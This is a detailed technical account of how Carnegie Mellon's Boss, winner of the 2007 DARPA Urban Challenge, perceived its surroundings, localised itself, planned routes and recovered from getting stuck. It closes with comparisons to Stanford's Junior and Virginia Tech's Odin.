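Boss predicted the movement of an object only if it had both flags. On a road, the software assumed that a vehicle would follow its lane, because even accurate measurements of a car's current speed and heading are of little use in predicting where it will be after the next bend. Where the driver had a choice, as at an intersection, the software made a separate prediction for each option.

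In car parks, which had no lanes, the software assumed that a vehicle would continue its current motion. This was accurate enough to predict up to three seconds ahead when the sensors gave enough detail to model the vehicle as a box. In the April 2007 paper, the team had wanted to predict up to ten seconds ahead, which is much easier if other drivers keep to marked lanes. The lane-based method therefore relied on drivers following the rules. It also needed an accurate map, since a lane drawn in the wrong place would give the wrong prediction.

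### Obstacle maps

Boss recorded stationary obstacles on a grid. The evidence for an obstacle in each cell depended on how many lidar points there the software had classified as non-ground. This evidence faded over time, but more slowly than it built up for a real obstacle, so a few stray readings would soon disappear, while a wall would stay on the map after Boss could no longer detect it.

The software also added tracked objects to this map if they were still and it had never observed them moving. Once an object had the "observed moving" flag, the software cleared the cells that object covered. Otherwise, a passing car would have left a trail of false obstacles. A separate map included moving objects and kept its readings for less time. It was noisier, and the software used it only to check features for the tracker.

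In April 2007 the team's software could locate traffic cones to within 25 centimetres, but it mistook grass for an obstacle and sometimes missed hanging cables. Later, dust at the qualifying event and a miscalibrated lidar in the final also produced false obstacles.

Kerbs are low and vary in shape, so they needed a different method. The software applied the Haar wavelet transform to the heights measured along a single lidar scan. This transform compares the average height of one half of a stretch with that of the other half. The difference is close to zero on a flat road, but 15 centimetres if a 15-centimetre kerb lies exactly between the halves. The software started with long stretches and repeatedly halved them. At each stage it estimated the normal slope of the road and classified each piece as road or non-road by how far it differed from that slope. The long stretches gave a rough position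 for the edge of the road, which the shorter ones refined.

### Staying in the lane

Boss's positioning unit combined GPS, inertial and wheel-rotation data 100 times a second. With standard GPS corrections, its expected error was about 0.3 metres. A more precise correction service reduced this to 0.1 metres, but even light overhead vegetation could interrupt the signal, and the unit then took about half an hour to recover it.

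The team traced the map's road shapes by hand from aerial images, which showed each bend accurately but could place the whole road a metre or more from its true coordinates. Boss might therefore have driven in the wrong part of the road even with a perfect GPS position.

The software first removed sudden jumps in the reported position. If Δx is the change in position over a time Δt, and v is the speed measured at the wheels, the software rejected the change when

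|Δx| > 1.05 v Δt + 0.02 metres.

The software rejected any change in position of more than 12.5 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, since Boss moved 10 centimetres in that time at 10 metres per second. It also rejected significant movements more than 30 degrees away from the direction Boss was facing. In either case, it estimated the movement from wheel speed and heading instead, and subtracted the jump from later GPS-based positions.

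Slow drift and map errors required a comparison with the road itself. Two lidars pointing down at the road measured the brightness of the surface as well as its distance. Painted lines are usually brighter than the road around them, so the software looked for a rise and a fall in brightness the right distance apart. After each metre of travel, it compared the paint it had found with the lane edges on the map. Suppose a lane's edge was 2 metres from its centre on the map, but Boss's estimated position implied that the painted line was 2.3 metres from the centre. The estimate was then wrong by 0.3 metres, in a known direction. The software averaged the errors from all the paint it had detected, ignoring any above 3 metres, and updated a running correction:

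new correction = old correction + α × average error.

A small value of α makes the correction change gradually, so that one misread patch of paint has little effect.

To test the system, the team covered the GPS antennas with aluminium caps. In one representative test, Boss stayed in its lane for more than 5.7 kilometres without GPS, although the positioning unit's error reached 2.5 metres. In the final, the system's correction to Boss's estimated position exceeded 0.5 metres for more than 16 minutes, about 6 percent of Boss's official time, and peaked at 2.5 metres. A Tahoe is about 2 metres wide, which leaves only 0.8 metres on each side in a 3.6-metre lane. Without a correction, an error of 2.5 metres would put most of the vehicle outside the lane.

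The figures for the final are the software's own estimates, and they combine errors in the map with errors in GPS. They still support Urmson and colleagues' judgement that without the system, Boss would probably have spent significant time off the road or in the wrong lane. A large GPS error caused another finisher, Odin, to drive partly off the road for some of the race.

The team built a road-shape estimator for dirt roads, which have no painted lines and change shape more often. *Fast Feature Detection and Stochastic Parameter Estimation of Road Shape* (Peterson, Ziglar and Rybski, 2008) describes how it used lidar to find features such as kerbs and earth banks at the road's edges. The estimator was a particle filter, which tested 500 guesses at the road's position, direction, curvature and width against new measurements. A guess scored badly if it put obstacles inside the road or if its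 edges were far from the kerbs the lidar had detected. The software kept the better guesses, varied them at random and repeated the process, producing a new estimate ten times a second.

The team switched off Boss's road-shape estimator for the final, although it had performed well in heavy testing and the course included two dirt roads. The points in DARPA's route file were close enough together, and the aerial images good enough, for the team to map every road beforehand, so Boss won without having to work out the shape of an unmapped road. Urmson and colleagues argued that most city driving could work this way because streets seldom change shape. They thought the next step was to map much larger areas and automatically detect when a road no longer matched its map.

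### Fixed thresholds and the absence of training

Boss's perception software used statistical methods such as the Kalman filter and the test for movement, but engineers chose fixed values for many of the numbers in them, including the minimum speed and level of evidence required in the movement test. They also set fixed time limits for the flags and a fixed minimum score for the sensor vote. The lane correction averaged measurements selected using a hand-set cut-off of 3 metres. The team adjusted many such values after test drives instead of training them on data.

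None of the team's descriptions of the race software mentions a perception component trained on data, though some of the sensors the team bought processed readings in their own control units and may have used such components. In April 2007, Urmson and colleagues did describe a program for preparing the map before a drive, which used neural networks to trace roads in aerial images. The 2008 paper describes tracing the roads by hand, so the program probably played little or no part in the race.

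## How Boss decided what to do

The object list, the obstacle maps and Boss's corrected position went to three layers of planning software. For a left turn, for example, the mission planner had already included the turn in the route. The behavioural layer made Boss wait until the turn was legal and safe, and the motion planner then steered Boss through it.

### Choosing a route

The mission planner converted DARPA's route file into a graph. Each waypoint became a node, with a one-way edge to every waypoint that a vehicle could legally reach next. A waypoint at a stop line therefore had one edge for each permitted way out of the intersection. The planner weighted each edge by expected travel time, distance and the complexity of the surroundings. It also penalized U-turns, so it could choose a slower route without a U-turn over one that used faster roads but required Boss to turn round.

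The planner calculated the lowest remaining cost to the next checkpoint from every waypoint on the map. At each waypoint, the best edge was the one whose own cost plus the remaining cost from its far end was lowest. If Boss missed a turn, the best route from its new position was already available. When Boss found a blocked road, the planner could recalculate everything almost immediately because the graph was small.

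Boss treated a road as blocked when obstacles on its map had stretched all the way across for about five seconds. The planner then added places to make a U-turn on both sides of the blockage and gave those turns a low cost. It also added a large penalty to the cost of driving through. Since somebody might clear the road later, the penalty decreased with time:

c = p × 2^(−a/h)

Here p is the initial penalty, a is the time since Boss last observed the blockage, and h is the half-life. Suppose that p is 40 minutes and h is 10 minutes (both invented), and that the detour takes 5 minutes longer than the blocked road would if it were open. The penalty falls to 20 minutes after 10 minutes, to 10 after 20, and to 5 after 30. After that, the blocked road's travel time plus the penalty is less than the detour's travel time, so Boss goes back to check the road.

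Urmson and colleagues chose exponential decay because the software sometimes detected only part of a barrier at a time and so recorded the same barrier several times. Four records would quadruple the penalty, but with exponential decay it would take only two more half-lives to fall to any given level than a single penalty would. If the penalty fell by a fixed amount per minute, it would take four times as long to disappear. However, Boss could waste time revisiting a barrier that nobody was going to remove, so the team suggested lengthening the half-life after each visit.

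Some obstacles, such as a few badly placed cones, made a road impassable without stretching across it. If the motion planner could not find a way through, the behavioural layer recorded a "virtual" blockage, which led the mission planner to find another route. Boss's sensors could not confirm that such a blockage had cleared, because they had never detected a complete barrier. The software therefore deleted all virtual blockages each time Boss reached a checkpoint.

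### Dividing up the driving

The behavioural layer worked differently on a road, at an intersection and in a "zone", meaning an open area such as a car park. In each context the software used only the information that mattered there. Most of its components belonged to one context:

| Context | Component | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| All | State estimator | Converted Boss's position into a place on the road map, such as a particular lane |
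| All | Goal selector | Gave the motion planner its next goals, including those for recovering from trouble |
| Road | Lane selector | Chose the best lane and started a merge into it |
| Road | Merge planner | Checked whether a merge was feasible |
| Road | Current scene reporter | Reduced the object list to a few facts, mainly the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead |
| Road | Distance keeper | Controlled the gap to the vehicle ahead |
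| Road | Vehicle driver | Combined these results into a speed, an acceleration and a lane for the motion planner |
| Intersection | Precedence estimator | Decided whether Boss could go |
| Intersection | Pan-head planner | Aimed the rotating sensor pods |
| Intersection | Transition manager | Held back the goal beyond the intersection until Boss could go |

In a zone, the behavioural layer specified only a target position and heading, such as those of a parking space, and the motion planner worked out how to get there.

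This division allowed the team to replace one part at a time. In April 2007, less than seven months before the race, the team had not finished the merge planner, and the lane selector simply moved Boss into the checkpoint's lane at a set distance before the checkpoint. In *Street smarts for Boss*, Baker and Dolan (2009) write that the layer had to accommodate constant changes in the rest of the software, and that its flexibility was important to the team's success. Both worked on this layer, so they were judging their own design.

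### Taking turns at a stop sign

At a four-way stop, Boss had to know the order in which vehicles had arrived. The team's April 2007 design worked roughly by recording each car's arrival time and tracking that car until it left, but the tracker was not reliable enough. A car could vanish from the object list for a moment and return with a new identifier, or appear as several objects at once. A program that tracked particular cars might treat the returning car as a new arrival and send Boss out ahead of it.

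By the time of the race, the software gave precedence to stop lines instead of cars. It drew an "occupancy polygon" at each stop line, extending 3 metres back along the lane, plus a metre of padding on every side. When the estimated position of any vehicle's front bumper, including Boss's, entered the polygon, the software recorded the time. It then sorted the occupied stop lines by arrival time. Boss could go once its line was first in the list and no vehicle was inside a larger polygon that covered the whole intersection.

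When a polygon became empty, the software still counted it as occupied for a short time. A car that briefly disappeared therefore kept its place in the order, even if it had a different identifier when it returned.

The size of the polygon was a compromise. A larger one tolerates larger errors in a car's estimated position. But if a second car pulls up just as the first leaves, a large polygon may never seem empty, so Boss gives the second car the first one's arrival time and lets both cars go. This mistake wastes a few seconds, whereas losing a car's place in the order could cause a collision.

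The software also adjusted other cars' arrival times by half a second to settle near ties. If a car on Boss's right reached its stop line 0.3 seconds after Boss, the software subtracted 0.5 seconds from that car's arrival time, so the car counted as arriving 0.2 seconds before Boss and went first. If a car on the left arrived 0.3 seconds before Boss, the software added 0.5 seconds, and Boss went first. The adjustment implemented the legal rule of giving way to the right and made small timing errors less important. But if four cars arrived together and all used this rule, each would wait for the one on its right until Boss's ten-second limit on deadlocks resolved the situation.

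Once Boss had started to cross an intersection, the behavioural layer could not cancel the manoeuvre. If another vehicle pulled out at the same moment, Boss relied on the motion planner to avoid it. Before entering, Boss checked that it could leave the intersection, so that it would not get stuck in the middle. If a vehicle blocked the exit when Boss's turn came, Boss waited 15 seconds for it to move and then looked for another route. If there was none, Boss treated the vehicle as broken down and tried to drive round it.

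### Finding a gap in moving traffic

Cars on a road without stop signs don't take turns with those waiting to cross it, so Boss had to find a gap. The software drew a "virtual lane" through the intersection along the path Boss wanted to take. Boss had to give way to traffic in any real lane that overlapped this path. To cross such a lane, it needed a gap in time of at least

required time = action time + system delay + spacing.

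The action time was how long Boss took to get through the intersection and into its new lane, starting from rest and accelerating gently. The system delay was the longest time the sensors and computers might take to respond. The spacing was at least one second between vehicles, or roughly one car length for every 10 miles per hour.

For each approaching car, the software then estimated

arrival time = distance ÷ (speed + one standard deviation).

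The distance runs along the road to the near edge of the overlap, which the team called the "crash point". The standard deviation measures the uncertainty in the car's estimated speed. Adding it to the speed makes a car seem faster when the sensor data are poor, so Boss needed a larger gap in those cases. Boss could go only if every approaching car's arrival time stayed above the required time for one full second. This wait protected it when the tracker briefly lost a car.

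These numbers are illustrative, except for the 30 mph speed limit (13.4 metres per second), the spacing and the one-second wait. If Boss has an action time of 4 seconds and a system delay of 0.5 seconds, adding the 1-second spacing gives a required time of 5.5 seconds. The software looks for cars over a length of road equal to the speed limit times the required time, plus a safety margin. With a margin of 10 metres, this is 13.4 × 5.5 + 10, or about 84 metres.

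Suppose also that the approaching cars travel at 12 metres per second, and that the standard deviation raises the speed the software uses to 13. A car 60 metres away then has an estimated arrival time of 60 ÷ 13 = 4.6 seconds, which is less than 5.5, so Boss waits.

A car 80 metres away has an estimated arrival time of 6.2 seconds, so the gap is long enough at first. The gap becomes too short when the car is 5.5 × 13 = 71.5 metres away. The car covers the 8.5 metres to that point in about 0.7 seconds, before the one-second wait is over, so Boss stays where it is.

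If the car starts 90 metres away, it needs about 1.5 seconds to reach the same point, and Boss goes after one second. The car is then 78 metres away and will actually arrive in 6.5 seconds. Boss should be clear after 4.5 seconds, two seconds before the car arrives.

Joining a lane usually requires a longer gap than crossing one, because Boss must also get up to speed. When Boss was joining a lane, the software therefore used the acceleration time in place of the action time if it was longer. For Boss's 7.5-second turn onto a 30 mph road, with the same delay and spacing as before, Boss needs 9 seconds and the software must look about 131 metres down the road. The software also used these stretches of road to decide where to aim the sensor pods.

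The method was cautious partly because it did not account for other drivers reacting to Boss. In the crossing example, Boss needs a gap of about 7 seconds between cars. If cars pass at random, with one every 3 seconds on average, only about one gap in ten is that long. Human drivers get through heavier traffic by edging forward until someone makes room. Urmson and colleagues noted that drivers show they are willing to let others in by slightly changing their speed and spacing, and that a driverless vehicle would have to interpret these changes to fit smoothly into traffic.

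The rules also covered only intersections where every conflicting lane either had a stop line or carried traffic with the right of way. The team called an intersection with four yield signs "ill formed" and did not guarantee that Boss would handle it correctly.

### Following and changing lanes

When Boss followed another vehicle, it tried to leave one car length for every 10 miles per hour of its own speed, subject to a fixed minimum. In the 2008 paper, the formula for the speed it should aim for is

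commanded speed = K × (actual gap − desired gap),

where K is a constant that determines how strongly Boss reacts to an error in the gap. This can't be right. If the gap were exactly as desired, the formula would tell Boss to stop. The text just after the formula also defines a symbol for the speed of the vehicle ahead, which does not appear in it. In their April 2007 paper, Urmson and colleagues give the formula as

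commanded speed = lead vehicle's speed + K × (actual gap − desired gap).

The missing term is almost certainly a printing error. Suppose the vehicle ahead is travelling at 10 metres per second, the desired gap is 11 metres, the actual gap is 15, and K is 0.5 per second. The 2007 formula gives a speed of 12 metres per second, so Boss would gradually close the gap. The 2008 version gives 2 metres per second, so Boss would fall further behind.

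To change lanes, Boss looked for a "slot" in the new lane. Two cars leave three slots, one ahead of both, one between them and one behind. The merge planner calculated whether Boss could get into each slot by speeding up or slowing down, keep the proper distance from the cars around it, and still reach the next checkpoint. For a slot between two cars, the gap had to be long enough for Boss plus the required spacing at both ends. The car in front also had to be travelling at least as fast as the one behind, or the gap would be closing.

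Boss had to finish the merge before it caught up with anything in its current lane. If Boss was moving at 12 metres per second and a truck 30 metres ahead was moving at 6, Boss would catch the truck in 5 seconds, after travelling 60 metres. The planner also considered the distances to blockages, the end of the lane and the next checkpoint, and used whichever distance was shortest.

When several slots were feasible, Boss took the one furthest forward if both lanes ran in the same direction, to save time. On a two-way road, where it used the oncoming lane to pass a stopped vehicle, it took the nearest slot to get back to its own side sooner.

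### Steering along a lane

Boss's motion planner had to produce paths that a Tahoe could follow, so it used a mathematical model of the vehicle. The model included the Tahoe's minimum turning radius, how quickly its steering wheel could turn, its acceleration and braking, and the delay before it responded to a command.

On a road, the planner first drew a line along the centre of the lane. It then chose a row of target points a fixed distance ahead, some on the line and others to the left or right. It calculated two paths to each point. One was smooth and began with the curvature Boss was already following. The other began with a sudden change of steering, for when Boss had to react quickly.

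A path had to end at the right position and heading, which amounts to three conditions, two for position and one for heading. The planner described the path by its length and by three values of curvature along it. The first curvature was fixed by the choice of a smooth or sharp start, which left three adjustable numbers to meet the three conditions. The planner took a first guess from a table calculated in advance and used the vehicle model to simulate where Boss would end up. It then corrected the guess by

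Δp = −J⁻¹C,

where C is the error in the end position and heading, and J is a matrix showing how that error changes when each of the three numbers changes slightly. The planner repeated this until the error was small enough. If Boss could not turn tightly enough to reach a target, the corrections generally failed to settle on an answer.

The planner then scored each path with a cost function that combined its smoothness, its distance from obstacles and its distance from the centre line. If a parked car stuck out into the lane, a path shifted away from the car could score better than the central one. Boss followed the path with the best score while the planner kept producing new ones.

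This method was fast and let Boss drive smoothly at the speeds it needed. But all the paths led a short way forward along the lane. When the lane was blocked or a turn was very tight, there might be no usable path among them, even if Boss could have escaped by reversing first.

### Manoeuvring in a car park

A car park has no lane to follow, and getting into a space may require several changes of direction. In car parks, Boss used a search method that Likhachev and Ferguson describe in detail in *Planning Long Dynamically-Feasible Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles*.

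The planner represented the car park as a lattice of possible states. Each state had a position, a heading and one of two speeds, one forwards and one in reverse. The planner included the direction of travel because stopping to change direction takes time. Short movements connected the states. The team had calculated these movements in advance using the vehicle model, so Boss could drive any sequence of them that did not hit an obstacle.

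A lattice that covers a large car park contains a great many states, so the planner used a detailed lattice only near Boss and near its goal, where precision mattered. There it allowed 32 headings at each position. Elsewhere it used a coarser lattice with 16 headings and fewer kinds of movement. The detailed lattice included all the headings and movements of the coarser one, so a path could cross between the two without a break. The planner could handle areas up to half a kilometre long and half a kilometre wide.

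The planner found paths with Anytime D*, a variant of the standard search method A*. For each state it reaches, A* adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the remaining cost, and it explores the states with the lowest totals first. If the estimates are never too high, the first complete path it finds is the lowest-cost path in the lattice. Multiplying the estimates by a number ε greater than 1 makes the search head more directly for its target and often finish much sooner. The resulting path may not be the best, but its cost is at most ε times that of the best one.

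Anytime D* starts with a large ε to get a usable path quickly, then reduces ε and improves the path while there is time. With ε = 2, for instance, the path's cost is at most twice the optimum. The method also repairs an existing path when the obstacle map changes, which is quicker than starting again. The planner searched backwards from the goal because new information usually concerned the area near Boss. A backward search reaches that area last, so a change there affected less of the work already done.

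Likhachev and Ferguson estimated the remaining cost in two ways. One was a table, calculated in advance, of the cost of driving between states in an empty area, which accounted for how a car turns but ignored obstacles. The other was a simple search on the current obstacle map, which could reveal a dead end but treated Boss as though it could turn on the spot. Using both kept the main search from wasting time on turns that a car can't make or routes that obstacles blocked.

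Boss began planning before it entered a car park. While it drove towards a parking space, a second copy of the planner planned the route from that space to the next destination, so Boss did not have to wait for a plan once it had parked. At the qualifying event, Boss was approaching a space when its sensors detected more of the car parked alongside. The planner replaced its original path with one that looped around and entered the space smoothly, which was quicker than stopping and backing up.

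The lattice planner was more flexible than the lane planner, but it needed more computing power and worked only at speeds below 15 miles per hour. Boss therefore used it on roads only for difficult manoeuvres and when the lane planner failed. *Motion Planning in Urban Environments* (Ferguson, Howard and Likhachev, 2008) also describes this arrangement. Other finishers used similar searches, such as the hybrid A* method in Stanford's Junior.

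### Getting unstuck

The team expected some plans to fail because of bugs, false obstacles or other vehicles behaving unpredictably. *Robust Mission Execution for Autonomous Urban Driving* (Baker, Ferguson and Dolan, 2008) lists blocked roads, stalled vehicles and tight manoeuvring among the situations for which the team designed recovery procedures. Recovery began when the motion planner reported that it could not reach a goal, or when Boss had moved less than 10 metres towards the goal in 90 seconds. The team chose these figures largely by experiment, and they represented the longest delay it realistically expected in normal driving.

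Boss had five recovery procedures:

| Procedure | When Boss used it | What Boss tried |
|---|---|---|
| Shimmy | Stuck in a lane | Points 20 to about 40 metres ahead, then 10 metres back, then ahead again, then a U-turn |
| Jimmy | Stuck at an intersection | The same exit by any path through the intersection, then other exits, then points beyond the intersection |
| Shake | Stuck in a car park | A triangular pattern of points around the original goal |
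| Bake | The other procedures had run out of options | Points further and further along the road network, by any path |
| Wiggle | Moved less than 1 metre in 5 minutes | A random short movement |

The team found that a shimmy distance of 20 metres usually gave Boss enough room to get past a stopped car. If Boss couldn't reach a point ahead, reversing 10 metres could give its sensors a better view of the obstacle. On a one-way road, where it couldn't make a U-turn, Boss eventually tried points more than 40 metres ahead and no longer had to stay near the lane.

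Shake relied on DARPA's guarantee that assigned parking spaces would be empty. If a space seemed occupied, the likely explanations were a sensor error or a vehicle temporarily in the way, so Boss kept repeating the pattern, at a slightly different angle each time, until it could get in. If Boss was trying to leave the car park, it looked for another exit instead.

The software controlled the risk through a "recovery level", which was zero in normal driving and rose by one after each failure. At higher levels, the goals were generally further away and Boss had more freedom to leave its lane or drive outside the road network. The lattice planner usually avoided oncoming lanes, but it could use them if nothing else worked. A successful recovery reset the level to zero, but the software stored the earlier level. If Boss got stuck again straight away, it resumed at a higher level than before.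 Without the stored level, Boss might have kept repeating the same small manoeuvre in front of the same obstacle.

The software ignored the obstacle map when it chose a recovery goal, because a false obstacle on the map might be why Boss was stuck. A goal based on the map could then repeat the error. The lattice planner still used the map to look for a collision-free path. If it found none, it reported another failure and the recovery level rose.

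Wiggle ran separately from the other procedures, in case all of them failed. Its random movements might free the vehicle physically or change the sensors' viewpoint enough to clear a false obstacle. The movements tended slightly forwards, so that Boss would make some progress even if it had to repeat them. After each one, the software could start again as though Boss had just been switched on there.

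In the final, Boss used its recovery system 17 times, for a total of 11 minutes, according to Urmson and colleagues' 2009 article. The first recovery level solved 14 of these problems, and spectators generally couldn't tell that anything had gone wrong. The other three took up more than half of the 11 minutes. The system also turned some errors into detours, including the two mistaken U-turns.

In the 2008 paper, the team called this robustness "a key element of winning the Urban Challenge". The other vehicles' results partly support that judgement. Two of the five eliminated vehicles, the XAV-250 and AnnieWAY, stopped and did not get going again in time. The XAV-250 had a similar recovery procedure, but its timer was set too long. Boss's first recovery attempt failed on at least three problems, any of which could have ended its race if it had just waited. However, nobody ran the course with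 Boss's recovery system switched off, so it is impossible to say how many of the 17 problems would have cleared up without it.

### The price of writing the rules by hand

The team built and tested Boss in 16 months. There were no recordings of different teams' driverless vehicles interacting in traffic, so a learned planner would have had no examples of an important part of the contest. The team could write California's traffic rules directly into code. The team used Boss's 3,000 kilometres of driverless running to find faults and adjust the software, which takes far less data than training a model to drive.

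Rules also made mistakes easier to trace. The team could record the messages between programs and play them back as though Boss were still driving. If Boss went out of turn, an engineer could check when the software had marked each stop line as occupied and which condition had allowed Boss to move. The engineer could then change that condition and replay the recording.

The main drawback was that many of the hand-chosen numbers suited a particular course. The merge planner, for example, assumed that Boss always needed 12 metres to move into the next lane. The team chose this figure by experiment and kept it constant for simplicity. At 30 miles per hour, Boss covered 12 metres in 0.9 seconds. At 60 miles per hour, it would cover them in less than half a second, much too short for a safe lane change. Other rules adapted better. For instance, the length of road that Boss checked before crossing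 depended on the speed limit.

Rules that worked separately could also work badly together. A false obstacle might cause the lane planner to fail, which would start a recovery procedure. That procedure might mark the road as blocked and lead the mission planner to choose a detour. Each program would have responded to its input as designed, but Boss would be driving away from an open road. The team tested for such problems with its 250 practice scenarios, which it repeated to check that a change in one component had not made the whole system worse.

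Testing could not cover every combination, and Urmson and colleagues knew of no formal method that could prove a whole vehicle would interact correctly with the world. Anytime D* provably finds a path within a known factor of the best one in its lattice, but the proof does not show that the obstacle map is correct or that another driver will stay in lane.

Boss's developers also acknowledged that the recovery procedures had made the software considerably more complex, and that Boss often took a long time to get out of trouble. They suggested that future vehicles could ask a person for help instead. This would simplify the software and speed up recovery, provided the vehicle did not ask so often that it lost the advantage of driving itself.

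## How the other five finishers were built

The teams behind the other five finishers disagreed about basic design questions, such as how far to trust DARPA's map and whether one planner could handle every kind of driving. Stanford's Junior, which came second, was the closest to Boss in design.

### How Junior found obstacles and its lane

Junior was a Volkswagen Passat with two quad-core computers in the boot. Its programs ran asynchronously, each publishing its results as messages and working on whatever data had arrived, without waiting for the others. Montemerlo and colleagues put the delay between a sensor reading and its effect on the steering or brakes at about 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 4 metres.

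The main obstacle sensor was the Velodyne lidar on the roof. The team used the spacing between the lidar's rings to find obstacles. A simple alternative, looking for points that lie well above one another, worked for cars and signposts, but the sensor's errors were too large to detect kerbs this way without many false alarms.

On flat ground, each of the 64 lasers traces a ring as the sensor spins. A small change in the height of the ground can greatly change the spacing between rings. Suppose the sensor is 2 metres up and two neighbouring beams point 8 and 7.5 degrees below the horizontal (invented figures). They reach flat ground 14.2 and 15.2 metres away, so the rings are almost a metre apart. With a 10-centimetre kerb 14.5 metres away, the upper beam hits the kerb 9 centimetres above the road, and the gap shrinks to 27 centimetres.

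The rings also move closer together on one side when the car leans. The software therefore calculated the expected spacing from the measured distance instead of from which laser had fired. Other lidars covered the blind spots near the car. Montemerlo and colleagues know of no case in the race in which Junior hit an obstacle or ran over a kerb.

Boss's tracker detected cars by their outlines, whereas Junior's detected moving objects by changes between laser scans. Junior's software reduced each scan to the distance of the nearest obstacle in each direction, then compared two scans taken a moment apart. If an obstacle appeared in space that had just been free, something had moved. The software then tracked the object with a particle filter, in which each guess was a rectangle with its own size, position and speed. Three sightings were usually enough for a reliable track.

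Junior's position relative to the map was often wrong by a metre or more during the race, so it also had to correct its estimate of where it was in the lane. It used a histogram filter, which divides the possible sideways errors into narrow bins and keeps a probability for each. Suppose there are three equally likely bins, for errors of 0, 0.5 and 1 metre. The lasers then detect a painted line in a place that is four times as likely if the error is 0.5 metres as if it is 0 or 1 metre. The probability of 0.5 metres rises from one-third to two-thirds, and the other two fall to one-sixth each. Detecting a kerb similarly lowered the probability of any error that would put the kerb inside the lane. Junior could keep two candidate corrections until it detected enough paint to choose between them, whereas Boss kept a single running correction.

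### How Junior chose what to do

Junior's route planner, like Boss's, calculated the cost of reaching the next checkpoint from everywhere on the map. It also allowed for manoeuvres that might fail:

V(x) = min over u of [c(x, u) + Σ p(y | x, u) V(y)]

V(x) is the expected cost from place x, u is a possible action, c is the cost of that action (mostly time), and p is the probability that the action takes Junior to place y. If the team gave a lane change a 10 percent chance of success at each place, Junior would have an 88 percent chance of getting across with twenty places to try it, but only 41 percent with five. Junior therefore tended to change lanes as early as it could. The planner also added time for left turns across traffic, so Junior sometimes took a slight detour to avoid one.

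On roads, the software simulated a set of paths parallel to the centre of the lane, some shifted sideways. It scored each path by the time it would take plus V at the path's end. This one calculation covered both lane changes and small swerves around parked cars, whereas Boss's software handled the two in separate layers.

A state machine with 13 modes, including one for waiting while another driver went out of turn, controlled the rest. At a four-way stop, Junior checked the zones near the other stop signs when it arrived and waited for any occupied ones to clear. To merge, it compared the distance and speed of approaching cars with fixed thresholds. At the qualifying event it pulled safely into eight-second gaps in two-way traffic, but the team thought it was too cautious and lowered the thresholds. After the race, the team concluded that the new thresholds were too low for faster traffic.

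Junior's state machine was hierarchical, with exceptional modes below the normal ones. The car entered these modes when it had waited too long or kept passing the same place. It could then cross the centre line, turn round or, as a last resort, head for a nearby GPS point without obeying traffic rules. If it kept circling without reaching a checkpoint, it skipped that checkpoint.

The final hardly tested these modes, because DARPA repeatedly paused Junior when it met a traffic jam. Montemerlo and colleagues were unsure whether Junior or any other contestant would have behaved sensibly in long traffic jams.

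### Hybrid A*

For car parks and U-turns, Junior used a search method called hybrid A*. Dolgov, Thrun and colleagues describe it in detail in *Practical Search Techniques in Path Planning for Autonomous Driving*. Ordinary A* on a grid moves from the centre of one cell to the centre of another, but a car follows curves that rarely pass through those centres. Hybrid A* keeps the grid but stores in each cell the exact position and heading at which a simulated car arrived there. Junior's grid covered 160 by 160 metres, with half-metre cells and headings grouped in 5-degree steps.

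The search runs as follows:

1. The planner stores Junior's exact position and heading in the cell that contains them.
2. It picks the stored state with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated remaining cost.
3. From there it simulates a short drive at each of several steering angles, forwards and in reverse, and rejects any that would hit an obstacle.
4. It finds the cell in which each drive ends. If the search has not used that cell before, the planner stores the exact end state there.
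5. It repeats steps 2 to 4. For some states, it also calculates the shortest path a car could take to the goal on empty ground, and adds that path if no obstacle is in the way.
6. Once it has a complete path, it smooths it.

For example, a car at (10.2, 5.3) metres that drives one metre straight along the first axis ends at (11.2, 5.3). Ordinary A* would record the car at the centre of its grid cell, (11.25, 5.25), 7 centimetres from its true position. In a tight space, a few such errors can make a path undrivable.

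But when two routes end in the same cell, the planner keeps only one exact state, and the one it discards might have led to the best path or the only one. Hybrid A* can therefore miss a path that exists, more often on a coarser grid. Unlike Boss's lattice planner, it also can't guarantee how close its path is to the best one, but Dolgov and colleagues found that in practice the path was usually close, and smoothing often turned it into the best one.

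Hybrid A* used the same two kinds of estimate of the remaining cost as Boss's lattice planner, one based on how a car turns and the other on the obstacles. In one of Dolgov and colleagues' examples, the search examined 21,515 states when guided by straight-line distance and 1,465 when guided by the turning-based estimate. In a scene with dead ends, it examined 68,730 states with the turning-based estimate alone and 10,588 with both.

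Step 5 is needed because short drives at a few fixed steering angles almost never end exactly at the goal. The planner tried the direct path more often as the search approached the goal, where obstacles were less likely to block it.

Junior also had to keep a comfortable distance from obstacles. If the penalty depends only on how close the nearest obstacle is, a narrow gap looks impassable, because every point in it is close to something. The team used this penalty instead:

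ρ = [α / (α + d_O)] × [d_V / (d_O + d_V)] × [(d_O − d_max)² / d_max²]

Here d_O is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and d_V is the distance to the line midway between obstacles. The constant α controls how quickly the penalty falls, and the penalty is zero when d_O exceeds d_max. On the midway line, d_V is zero, so the penalty is also zero, however narrow the gap. With α at 1 metre, the first factor alone would give a penalty of 0.4 in the middle of a gap 3 metres wide.

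The planner smoothed the path by shifting its points to reduce a weighted sum of this penalty, collisions, bends too tight for the car and uneven steps. Searching and smoothing together typically took 50 to 300 milliseconds. The search was quicker in the race than in tests because the car parks were nearly empty, so the race was an easy test of the method. The team ran its most complicated example, a maze, in simulation.

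### Odin's competing behaviours

Virginia Tech (2007) describes the team behind Odin, a converted Ford Escape, as engineering and geography students. Odin was the only finisher without a Velodyne. Machine Design's *Drive-by-wire control makes driving decisions almost human* reports that three laser scanners on its bumpers covered the full circle 12.5 times a second, while four on the roof rack detected kerbs and potholes and checked blind spots. Bacha and colleagues' *Odin* (2008) adds that the car used GPS and prior knowledge of the area to identify roads.

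*VictorTango Architecture for Autonomous Navigation in the DARPA Urban Challenge* describes the team's software as "deliberative-reactive-deliberative". A deliberative program looks ahead and compares plans, while a reactive one responds to the current situation. Odin planned its route at the top level and its exact path at the bottom. In between, separate driving behaviours reacted to traffic, and each handled a task such as passing or waiting its turn at an intersection.

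Two behaviours can produce conflicting commands. If a stopped car blocks the right lane just before a right turn, the passing behaviour selects the left lane while the route-following behaviour selects the right. The Virginia Tech thesis *A Portable Approach to High-Level Behavioral Programming for Complex Autonomous Robot Applications*, by Hurdus (2008), describes a two-stage solution. First, a hierarchical state machine selected the behaviours that applied in the current situation, so an intersection behaviour would be inactive in a car park. More than one could still be active, so a second stage, called command fusion, combined their outputs into one set of commands. A simple fusion rule for speed would be to use the lowest speed requested.

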